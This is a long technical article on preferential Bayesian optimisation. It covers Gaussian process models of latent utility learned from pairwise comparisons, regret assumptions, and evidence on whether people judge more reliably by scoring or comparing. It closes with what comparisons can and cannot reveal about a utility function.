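# Bayesian optimisation from human preferences: the problem setting, regret, and utilities versus pairwise comparisons

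## What is being optimised when nobody can score the options?

Preferential Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best option in a large range when a person can say which of two options is better but cannot reliably score either one. It is a branch of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model of an unknown function to search for its maximum with few evaluations. Each evaluation returns the person's choice instead of the number used in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, such as the strength of an alloy or the error rate of a neural network.

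The objective is still a function. Researchers assume that each option x has some value f(x) to the person, called the latent utility, and that the person's choices depend on it. Nobody, including the person, observes f. The goal is to find the option x* that maximises f.

These methods suit problems where people recognise what they like but cannot score it numerically. Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, set the parameters of a fluid animation system using feedback from users who were shown examples. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, tested their method on thermal comfort, where a building's occupants must experience both conditions before they can compare them. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026)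 applies the idea to a wearable robot that helps people walk.

Suppose a room has three temperature settings, A, B and C, whose true utilities for the one person working there are 2, 1 and 0. Anyone who could see these utilities would choose A. The difficulty is finding A without seeing them.

### The standard loop

Bayesian optimisation is worth using when only a limited number of evaluations is practical. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) describes a typical problem as having at most a few hundred evaluations, no more than about 20 adjustable inputs, no derivatives, and no known helpful structure such as concavity. Evaluations may be limited because each one takes hours of computing, uses up laboratory materials, or requires an answer from a human subject who will tolerate only so many questions.

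The procedure first evaluates a few options spread over the range and fits a model of f to their scores. It then repeatedly uses the model to choose the next option, obtains a noisy score for it, and updates the model. When the budget runs out, it returns either the option with the best score or the one with the highest predicted score.

The model is nearly always a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The values of f at any finite set of options have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify the process. The mean is usually zero before any data arrive. The kernel k(x,x') is the covariance between f(x) and f(x'), so it determines how similar we expect the values at two options to be. A common choice for temperatures is k(x,x') = exp(−a(x − x')²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring settings and close to 0 for distant ones. The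 constant a controls how quickly f can change with temperature.

Suppose each score equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The updated distribution, the posterior, is then another Gaussian process, and Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give its mean m(x) and variance s²(x) exactly:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

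Here y is the list of scores, K is the matrix of kernel values between each pair of options already tried, I is the identity matrix, and k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each of those options.

With a single score, the formulas reduce to ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the algorithm has tried B and received a score of 1, with k(B,B) = 1 and noise variance 0.25. The posterior mean at B is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the variance is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2. For a nearby temperature whose kernel value with B is 0.5, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is 0.8. A temperature too far away to be correlated with B keeps its original mean of 0 and variance of 1.

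What to try next depends on the acquisition rule. One could always choose the option with the largest variance, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that this wastes evaluations on regions where no maximum is likely. It also takes no account of the scores, since y does not appear in the variance formula. Always choosing the highest mean has the opposite fault, because the search settles too early on a local peak. Their upper confidence bound rule adds the two together and picks the option that maximises

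m(x) + √β · s(x),

where β sets the weight on uncertainty. With √β = 2, the three temperatures just described get 1.69 (B), 2.19 (its neighbour) and 2.00 (the distant one). The neighbour goes next: its estimated value is decent, and it is still uncertain enough to turn out much better.

Another popular rule, expected improvement, measures how much a new evaluation would, on average, add to the best value found so far. This assumes that evaluations return values.

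### One bit in place of a number

Now take the scores away. The algorithm shows the person two options, x and x', and the person picks one. This query is a duel, and it returns a single bit: 1 for x, 0 for x'. People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the model treats the answer as random:

P(x preferred to x') = μ(f(x) − f(x')).

The link function μ is increasing, takes values between 0 and 1, and satisfies μ(0) = 1/2. Two equally good options are therefore equally likely to be chosen, and the better of two unequal options is more likely to be chosen. The usual choice is the logistic function μ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

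Under that model, A beats B with probability μ(1) = 0.731. B beats C with the same probability, because only the difference in utility matters. A beats C with probability μ(2) = 0.881. So the person picks the worse setting in more than a quarter of the duels between neighbours, and in about one in eight duels between A and C, the two settings furthest apart in utility.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) models the randomness as a fluctuation in how good each option feels at the moment of comparison, with a fresh noisy utility each time an option is compared. If the noise on each option is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the link becomes Φ(u/(√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 1, the probabilities in the temperature example become 0.760 and 0.921. The same utilities give somewhat different choice probabilities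 under a different link, so the link is an assumption in its own right.

Replacing a numerical score with a one-bit preference changes every part of the optimisation loop, starting with the search space. The goal is to find one option, but each query is a pair. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the paper that gave the field its name, stresses this mismatch. Three temperatures form three distinct pairs, but a hundred form 4,950, and tuning a device with two dials becomes a search over four numbers. Every pair's win probability comes from the same f, so the pairs need not be learned separately, which would be impractical. If the person picks A over B, the estimate of f(A) rises, and with it the predicted chance that A beats C, even though C has not yet appeared in a comparison. A kernel on single options induces a kernel on pairs, called the dueling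 kernel, which carries information from one comparison to another.

The exact formulas for m and s² also stop applying. They hold because a Gaussian prior combined with Gaussian noise gives a Gaussian posterior. A yes-or-no answer instead contributes a factor μ(f(x) − f(x')), and a Gaussian multiplied by an S-shaped curve is no longer Gaussian. Suppose the model starts with variance 1 at each temperature and no correlation between them, so that the difference f(A) − f(B) has mean 0 and variance 2. After the answer "A", the distribution of this difference is skewed to the right, with its peak at about 0.67, because the S-curve reduces the negative side and leaves most of the positive side.

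A standard remedy, the Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian at that peak with matching curvature. Here the fitted variance of the difference is about 1.38, whereas scoring A and B once each, with noise variance 0.25 as before, would have reduced it to 0.4. With scores, the remaining uncertainty depends only on which options the algorithm tried, but with duels it also depends on the answers, because the curvature at the peak depends on the estimated utilities.

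Expected improvement is normally measured against the best value observed so far, but duels don't provide one. After fifty duels the algorithm has fifty winners and no observed value for any of them, so it has to estimate their values from the model. González and colleagues instead use the soft-Copeland score, the probability that an option would beat an opponent drawn at random from the whole range. With the three temperatures as the range, A scores (0.5 + 0.731 + 0.881)/3 = 0.704, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0.296. This is the same order as their utilities, so maximising the score leads to the same option as maximising f. But the algorithm has to estimate the score from the model too, and every new answer can change the estimate.

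Pairwise comparisons complicate the balance between exploration and exploitation. In the standard problem, an algorithm can alternate between evaluating promising options and trying unfamiliar ones. It can also evaluate its current best option again to estimate that option's value more precisely. Comparing the best option with itself gives no information, because each side wins with probability one half whatever the option's value. The algorithm has to pair it with a different option, so it must balance exploration and exploitation within each pair as well as across the sequence.

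The most informative duel is the one whose win probability is most uncertain, which isn't necessarily the one whose outcome is hardest to predict. González and colleagues illustrate the difference with two options of nearly equal utility. The outcome of a duel between them is close to fifty-fifty, and it stays that unpredictable after a thousand duels, when more data would add almost nothing to the estimate of the win probability. Uncertainty about the probability itself does shrink with data. The rule that did best in their experiments pairs an option that is likely to be the best with the opponent for which the win probability is least certain.

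| | Standard Bayesian optimisation | Preferential Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Query | One option, x | A pair, (x, x') |
| Data | A noisy score of f(x) | One bit, equal to 1 with probability μ(f(x) − f(x')) |
| Posterior over f | Gaussian, with exact formulas | Skewed, usually approximated |
| Best value so far | Available, up to noise | Only a model estimate |
| Repeating the favourite | Sharpens its estimated value | Uninformative against itself |
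| Exploration | Over time | Over time and within each pair |

### What the theory takes for granted

Anyone can run this loop without promising that it works. A guarantee needs assumptions, and Xu and colleagues set out a fairly typical list.

The range of options must be compact, which for a thermostat means an interval that includes both endpoints. A continuous utility then reaches its maximum at some x* in the range. This assumption is rarely restrictive in practice, because people can usually rule out absurd settings before they start.

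The most important assumption limits how complicated f can be. Every kernel has a collection of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of the bumps k(·,x) and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm measures a function's complexity relative to the kernel. It is small for functions that give similar values to similar options and large for functions that jump between them. For example, if two temperatures half a degree apart have kernel value 0.9, the simplest function that equals 1 at both has a squared norm of about 1.05, while the simplest function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a squared norm of 20. The theory requires f to have norm at most some finite number B, which is unrelated to the temperature B.

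Requiring f to belong to the RKHS is a mild assumption, since functions from the RKHSs of common kernels can approximate any continuous function on a compact set. The bound B on its norm is more restrictive. If k(x,x) is at most 1, as the theory normally assumes, then f lies between −B and B everywhere, and no two utilities differ by more than 2B. With B = 2, every win probability in the Bradley-Terry model falls between 0.018 and 0.982, which rules out a person who is never wrong.

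Nobody knows the right bound in advance. Xu and colleagues assume only that a bound exists, and they suggest doubling the current guess whenever the recorded answers look too improbable under it.

Under the Gaussian process prior, f is a random draw, whereas under the bounded-norm assumption it is a fixed unknown function and only the answers are random. Srinivas and colleagues analyse both cases when the feedback is scores. Xu and colleagues treat f as fixed in their algorithm, but they keep the word "Bayesian" because kernel methods and Gaussian processes are closely related mathematically.

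The remaining assumptions concern the person. The link function is assumed to be known. Most of the theory uses the logistic link, though Xu and colleagues report that their result extends to other links under mild conditions. Answers are assumed to be independent, so if a person compares A and B ten times, each answer has a 0.731 chance of being "A" regardless of the others. A person who remembers the previous reply and repeats it to be consistent breaks this assumption, and ten identical answers then look like far stronger evidence than they are. The utility must also stay fixed, but *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) warns that people may change their objective during the optimisation, even when they only make pairwise comparisons. Finally, a single f is assumed to underlie the answers, which fails for anyone who prefers A to B, B to C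 and C to A.

### Where the problem came from

The comparison model is much older than the optimisation. In 1927 the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone proposed his law of comparative judgment for deriving measurements from pairwise comparisons of things like the felt heaviness of weights or the extremity of written opinions. The Gaussian link comes from his model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model with the logistic link in 1952. Both are still used. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025), for example, uses the Gaussian version and adds a threshold for differences too small to notice, which allows a third response.

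Bayesian optimisation developed separately. Frazier traces it to work by Harold Kushner in 1964 and by Antanas Žilinskas and Jonas Močkus in the 1970s. It became popular in machine learning after 2012, when researchers used it to tune neural networks.

In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) placed a Gaussian process prior on an unobservable utility. They modelled the answers with Gaussian noise, as Thurstone had, and used the Laplace approximation for the intractable posterior. Their method learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and they left for future work how to choose comparisons that would make learning faster.

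Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, arrived at the sequential problem through web search. A search engine cannot easily measure how satisfied a user is with a page of results, but it can interleave the results of two ranking methods and record which method's links attract more clicks. They named the problem of choosing such comparisons well "dueling bandits", after the "multi-armed bandit", the standard model of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payoffs. Their options formed a continuous space, and they assumed a strictly concave utility, shaped like a single smooth hill that an algorithm can climb by trying small steps.

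The name "dueling bandits" now usually refers to a different version, which Yue, Broder and colleagues studied at the same time in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. There the options are a finite list of K items. The items need not have utilities, only a consistent order and win probabilities that behave sensibly along it. The Bradley-Terry model is one of several that meet these conditions. Because the setting has no notion of similarity between items, comparing two of them gives no information about how a third, untested item would fare. The best algorithm in the paper has an expected regret (the accumulated shortfall from showing options other than the best) that grows in proportion to K, and the authors prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

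That is fine for five hand-built ranking methods, but for a thermostat with a continuous dial, K is infinite and the guarantee is meaningless. The kernel setting avoids this problem because a duel at 21 degrees also informs the estimate at 21.5. González and colleagues measured the difference on a standard two-dimensional test function with about 900 grid points. The bandit method had to visit every point before it could improve, and they ran it for 4,000 iterations, while their own method proposed its solution after 200 duels. A simulator produced the answers using exactly the logistic link that the model assumed, so although the experiment is good evidence that sharing information between options helps, it provides no evidence about people.

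By then, *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) had presented learning from a user's preferences as an extension of the standard loop. González and colleagues objected that the expected-improvement rule in this earlier line of work chose duels too greedily. Their own rules were also heuristics, supported by experiments rather than theorems.

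In 2024, Xu and colleagues proved the first bound on total regret for preferential Bayesian optimisation over a continuous range, counting the regret of both options in every duel. Pásztor and colleagues published a different algorithm and bound the same year. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) tightened both bounds, so that the number of duels needed grows at the same rate as the number of scores needed when options can be scored directly. Its motivating application was choosing prompts for large language models.

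Work on the model has moved more slowly. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a small decision tree, so the person choosing can see why the system favours an option. But Gaussian processes are still the norm. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), for example, starts from the pairwise model and the Laplace approximation that Chu and Ghahramani introduced in 2005.

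## Why can a person not simply report the utility?

Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, recommend comparisons for settings where absolute scores are "unavailable, too noisy, costly, or ill-defined". Papers on preferential Bayesian optimisation often treat these different problems as one. If scores are noisy, the person has a value in mind but reports it inaccurately, and training and reference examples can make the reports more consistent. If scores are costly, the number exists and someone could pay to measure it. If scores are ill-defined, the person may have no number in mind, in which case none of these remedies would help.

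### Unsteady scales

Suppose the person in the room scores each temperature instead of comparing them. In the morning they try A and give it 2, its true utility. After lunch they are in a better mood, everything feels 1.5 points nicer, and B gets 2.5. The scores now put B above A. A duel would have avoided this, because a shift b that applies to both options cancels:

μ((f(A) + b) − (f(B) + b)) = μ(f(A) − f(B)).

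The usual model, which treats each score as the true value plus independent noise, doesn't account for such a shift. Under that model, the errors average out when the question is repeated. But a good mood raises every score given that afternoon, and someone who scores each setting relative to the one before carries the error in one score into the next. Collecting more scores the same afternoon doesn't fix either problem.

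People often use the same rating scale differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects and then, after a two-day rest, to compare pairs of the same paintings. Five experts judged each of three genres. Although the experts could look at reference paintings for the score levels throughout, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may come from the paintings, since each panel saw a different genre.

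A fairer test is to convert each expert's ratings into comparisons and measure agreement on the same pairs. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs when their ratings were converted, against 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. Part of the gap may be because the experts always rated the paintings first, and so knew them better by the time they compared them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports the same pattern for eight people judging image captions, who were also faster at comparing than at rating.

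For a thermostat with one user, though, it hardly matters that a colleague would use higher numbers, as long as the user's own scale stays consistent over time. Sometimes it does. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay. No rating changed by more than one point, and the average change was at most 0.33. Similarity may be easier to score than comfort, but this result is a good reason not to assume that scores always drift.

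### Utility as a record of choices

The conceptual objection applies even to someone who rates settings with perfect consistency. In the ordinal theory of utility, which is standard in economics, a utility function is a compact record of what a person would choose. The inequality f(A) > f(B) means only that the person would choose A over B. If someone ranks setting A above B and B above C, the utilities 2, 1 and 0 describe that ranking, but so do 100, 5 and −3. On this view, the question "What is your utility for B?" has no correct answer, because the theorist picks the numbers to fit the person's choices.

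A utility is cardinal if the differences between its values are meaningful, as well as their order. Expected utility theory derives such a function from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C, then B's utility must be halfway between those of A and C. For example, the utilities of A, B and C could be 2, 1 and 0, but not 100, 5 and −3.

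The latent utility in preferential Bayesian optimisation is also more than ordinal, because the gap between two values determines how often the person picks the better option. This doesn't make the utility easier to report, because to state the gap between A and B, the person would have to know, for example, that they would pick A in 73 duels out of 100.

So in both theories an observer infers utility from choices. This works only if the choices come from one stable set of values.

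### When choices and prices disagree

Xu and colleagues write that humans are "bad at sensing absolute magnitude" and find it much easier to compare. For the second claim they cite, among other sources, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. That study tested whether two ways of asking produce the same ranking, and found that they often did not, but it didn't test which task is easier.

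The gambles came in pairs with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each was worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. In every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students priced the long shot higher.

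| Experiment | Participants | Price requested | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real play | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Carelessness doesn't explain these results. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled both answers as coming from one true ranking plus random slips, but even the best-fitting version required the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, and they were not. The effect also persisted with real stakes in the third experiment, where each student gave every choice and price three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose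 money on average.

The proposed explanation is a form of anchoring. Someone pricing a bet starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such obvious starting point. In the first experiment, selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for safe bets averaged 7 cents below it.

The second experiment showed that choices have peculiarities too, so we cannot assume that they reveal the real utility and that only prices are distorted. Across its 49 pairs, the difference between the two possible losses had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of people choosing the safe bet, but had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes affected prices but not choices. People gave weight to different features of the same bets when choosing than when pricing, which is why Lichtenstein and Slovic distrusted utilities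 inferred from either kind of response.

A selling price expresses a choice between a gamble and a sum of money, so strange prices are a problem for ordinal utility even if only choices count. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet. No utility function can fit his answers, because they form a cycle.

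Of the 11 students interviewed after the third experiment, six changed some answers after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing the trading argument. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

A model fitted to duels may still predict further duels well, because they all require the same kind of response. But the person will eventually use the winner on its own, and may then judge it differently. One student explained that his assessment of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". Similarly, an office worker will spend the winter at one temperature, and the setting that wins side by side may not be the one that feels best by itself.

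### When a score costs more

Sometimes the reason is practical rather than psychological. The utility may be a physical quantity that an instrument could measure, but a reliable measurement takes more work than a comparison. Lazzaro and colleagues give the example of protein engineering, where a researcher can often tell which of two candidates fluoresces more under identical conditions without a full calibration. The same can hold for a material's stability or its band gap, an electronic property.

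They assert this advantage without testing it, and it depends on the task. Comparing two glowing samples side by side is quick and easy, but comparing two room temperatures means sitting through both, so one comparison can take as long as giving two scores. Xu and colleagues reduce this time by comparing each new setting with the previous one, which works as long as the occupant remembers how the previous one felt.

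### Scores and comparisons on the same tasks

There is a simple argument that scores can never be the worse choice. Anyone with scores for A and B can see which is higher, so the scores contain the comparison and something extra. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the assumption behind it, which is that comparisons derived from scores are as accurate as those people make directly. They ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each, and assigned each worker at random to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger one. The revised version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives these results:

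| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
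| Image search relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

For taglines and search relevance, which have no correct answer, "error" means disagreement between workers. Comparing had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, though the two-point gaps for spelling and taglines are too small to mean much. It was also faster in all seven. The times probably overstate this advantage a little, because the comparison version grouped the same questions into pairs and so required fewer answers.

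The simple argument fails because the two formats have different amounts of noise. In the temperature example, a duel between A and B picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. If the person instead scores both settings, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s on each score, the scores come out in the wrong order with probability Φ(−1/(√2·s)). This exceeds 27% once s is above about 1.15, so a single duel then orders A and B more reliably than two scores do. With less noise, the scores are more reliable and also indicate how far apart the settings are.

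Estimating a whole list of values is harder than ordering one pair. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* treats the case of n answers spread evenly over d items, with noise variance σ² when people compare and σ_c² when they score. The best achievable squared error is proportional to d/n in both formats, so neither the number of items nor the number of answers decides between them. Comparing wins when

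b_u σ² < σ_c²,

and scoring wins when

b_ℓ σ² > σ_c².

The factors b_u and b_ℓ depend on the range of the true values and on σ. Between the two thresholds, which are far apart, the theory does not determine which method is better. With the constants Shah and colleagues proved in 2014, true values between −1 and 1, and σ = 1, comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if the scores have about 10,000 times as much noise variance as the comparisons.

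The real crossover is evidently much lower. When the researchers combined the answers of five workers, comparisons gave a smaller squared error than scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores were slightly more accurate for spelling (0.350 against 0.358), where the two formats had been about equally noisy. The condition is therefore qualitatively right, but nobody could use it to calculate in advance which format would be more accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest trying both formats on a few questions with known answers and measuring the noise. Matters of taste have no known answers, so the nearest substitute is to ask the same questions twice.

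### How comparisons go wrong

A good mood lifts both options and cancels out of a duel, but an irrelevant feature that makes one option more attractive does not. If g(x) is the pull of that feature, the probability of choosing x becomes

μ(f(x) + g(x) − f(x') − g(x')),

and the optimiser searches for the maximum of f + g instead of f. The answers may fit the model perfectly, so nothing in the data gives the problem away.

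Scores can show the same bias, but there is evidence that comparisons show more of it. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied four language models as judges of written answers in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers, and in about 9% when it scored each one separately. In another test, both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well and differed only in a feature of this kind. The judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

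The scores may be hard to sway with flattery partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives most answers the same score will also miss small real improvements. The judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, well behind today's best.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that both people and newer language models judged quality more accurately by comparing than by scoring. A language model wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers either compared pairs or scored each document against an expert checklist. The comparisons favoured the better document 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the checklist scores, and took a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 4.7. All eight language models tested as judges also did better when comparing than when scoring.

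But the better documents tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers reversed which document was longer, and they estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held across all the comparisons, removing it would leave a success rate of about 56%, close to the checklist's 54%, although the checklist figure has not been corrected for length. Length may also be a legitimate part of quality in legal work, where being thorough takes more words. Comparing documents may make judges more sensitive to every difference, relevant or not, which would reconcile these results with those of Tripathi and colleagues.

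Order is another source of bias. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of one test partly because those models strongly favoured a particular position, and they showed the remaining judges each pair in both orders. Suppose a person favours the first option shown by 0.5 units of utility. A then beats B with probability 0.818 when A comes first and 0.622 when it comes second. The average, 0.720, is close to the unbiased 0.731, so randomising the order removes most of the bias. Randomising is harder when each new temperature is compared with one tried earlier, because the new one always comes second.

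The painting experts may have had a similar leaning. Each of them picked the painting labelled A in more than half of the comparisons, with rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. They may have preferred one side of the screen, or the better painting may have been labelled A more often.

Another problem is that people who are nearly indifferent between two options may change their answer when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices between AI responses after three days and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. With so few answers, that gap could be chance, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts a gap in this direction. Under the model, two independent duels between A and B agree 61% of the time, and two between A and C agree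 79% of the time. Inconsistency on close pairs is therefore no sign that the model is wrong, but it does mean that a single answer about such a pair provides little information.

A "no difference" button is of limited help because people disagree about when to press it. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the experts' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. Comparing also doesn't remove differences of taste. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists agreement rates from earlier work: 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for judgements of helpful and harmless answers, and 60% for music.

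Quick answers can still add up to a tiring session. The painting experts spent about 7 hours in total on ratings and 108 on comparisons, or roughly half an hour and seven hours per expert, because the study collected 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparisons. These totals don't show whether the experts' answers got worse as they went on. Faster answers may also be less careful. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have compared faster partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length.

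### Choosing what to ask

Comparisons are the better choice when a person's scores are much noisier than their choices, when trying two options takes little more time or effort than trying one, and when the options don't differ in some eye-catching but irrelevant way. They also suit a search that only has to find the best option. A building manager who needs to know whether the best temperature is comfortable enough must also ask for a rating, because setting A can win every comparison even when all three settings are miserable. Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods, ordering the paintings with comparisons and setting the scale with a few ratings on which the experts agreed.

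For the thermostat, a small trial could settle whether to ask the occupant for scores or comparisons. The occupant would score A, B and C on two different days and compare each pair twice, once in each order. If the ranking from the scores changes more often than the repeated comparisons contradict each other, comparisons are worth the loss of detail. If the scores hold steady, there is little reason to discard them.

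## What can comparisons reveal about a utility, and what stays hidden?

Suppose the occupant of the room answers so many duels that we know every win probability exactly, from the 73.1% for neighbouring settings to the 88.1% for A over C. Many different utility functions still fit these probabilities. They all have their maximum at the same setting, but more comparisons cannot tell us which one is the occupant's.

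### Shift, scale and order

The win probabilities in a duel depend only on the difference between the two options' utilities, usually written h(x,x') = f(x) − f(x'). Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 therefore produce the same win probabilities as 102, 101 and 100. Xu and colleagues prove that their method learns the differences between the options it has compared, and note that it cannot learn f(x) itself.

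The unknown constant also inflates the apparent uncertainty. If a model starts with independent utilities of variance 1 for A, B and C, one third of each variance comes from a shift shared by all three, and no answer can reduce that part. *DT-PBO* removes it by requiring the utilities to sum to zero, which does not change the predicted duels.

Comparisons also leave the scale of f undetermined. Under the Gaussian link, doubling every utility and doubling σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each option, leaves every win probability unchanged, so the data can only determine utilities in units of the noise. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) therefore fixes the noise variance at 1/2.

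The logistic link has no explicit σ, but it also fixes the utility's scale. Kayal and colleagues point out that it arises when the noise on each option follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The standard Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a utility gap of 1 is about 0.78 standard deviations of that noise.

If the answers contain no noise, they again reveal only the order of the options, so utilities of 2, 1.99 and −50 fit as well as 2, 1 and 0. The data cannot determine the overall variance of the kernel either, so *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* sets it to 1.

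A Gaussian process fitted to noise-free comparisons still produces a curve with definite heights. Those heights come from the kernel, which makes some of the curves that match the person's ranking more probable than others. A reader of the plot could easily mistake the heights for something the person revealed.

### Size comes from mistakes

We can estimate the size of the gap between two options' utilities from how often the person picks the worse one. Under the logistic link, a win rate p for the better option corresponds to a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 0.731 gives a gap of 1, and nine wins out of ten give a gap of 2.2. Ten wins out of ten give no finite estimate on their own, because every increase in the gap makes the answers more probable. Only the prior, or the bound on the RKHS norm, then keeps the estimate finite.

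Duels measure small utility gaps more precisely than large ones. The standard error of a gap u estimated from n duels is roughly 1/√(n·μ'(u)), where μ' is the slope of the link function. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 400 duels when the two options are equal, 510 when the gap is 1, and 15,000 when the gap is 5. The estimate depends on how often the person picks the worse option, which at a gap of 5 happens only about once in 150 duels.

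The curvature constant κ measures this difficulty. It is the largest value of 1/μ'(f(x) − f(x')) over all pairs. For the three temperatures, the widest gap in utility is 2, so κ = 1/(0.881 × 0.119) = 9.5. Kayal and colleagues give the example of a utility that ranges from −5 to 5, for which κ exceeds 22,000.

Intermediate options can reduce the number of duels needed. Measuring a gap of 10 to the same precision takes about 2.2 million direct duels, but if nine other options divide it into ten gaps of 1, about 51,000 duels between neighbours are enough. This method adds up gaps that the person never compared directly, so it relies on the link function being right.

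### Does the choice of link matter?

A win rate of 0.731 corresponds to a gap of 1 under the logistic link and 0.87 noise standard deviations under the Gaussian link. With Benavoli and colleagues' convention for the noise, the gap is 0.62. Utilities from two papers therefore cannot be compared without checking the link and the noise scale, even if both papers describe the same person.

These are just different units. The links differ in substance only when gaps are combined. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.731, then A beats C with probability 0.881 under the logistic link and 0.891 under the Gaussian. Even if we knew those first two rates exactly, it would take about 4,000 duels between A and C for the difference to reach two standard errors, which is more than anyone optimising a thermostat will collect.

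The links diverge more when one option is much better than the other. At four times that gap, the worse option wins 1.8% of comparisons under the logistic link and 0.7% under the Gaussian. A mistake in an obvious comparison is therefore less probable under the Gaussian link and shifts the fitted utilities further towards the wrong answer. Someone who expects occasional careless answers has a reason to prefer the logistic link.

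Researchers often choose the link function for convenience. The Gaussian link allows an exact description of the posterior, while the confidence sets of Xu and colleagues and those in *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) use the logistic link.

### Why the maximum is still identifiable

This ambiguity doesn't change where the maximum is. If f is highest at A, so are f + 100, 3f and every other increasing transformation of f. The best option is also the one that wins at least half its duels against every other option, which an observer could check without assigning utilities.

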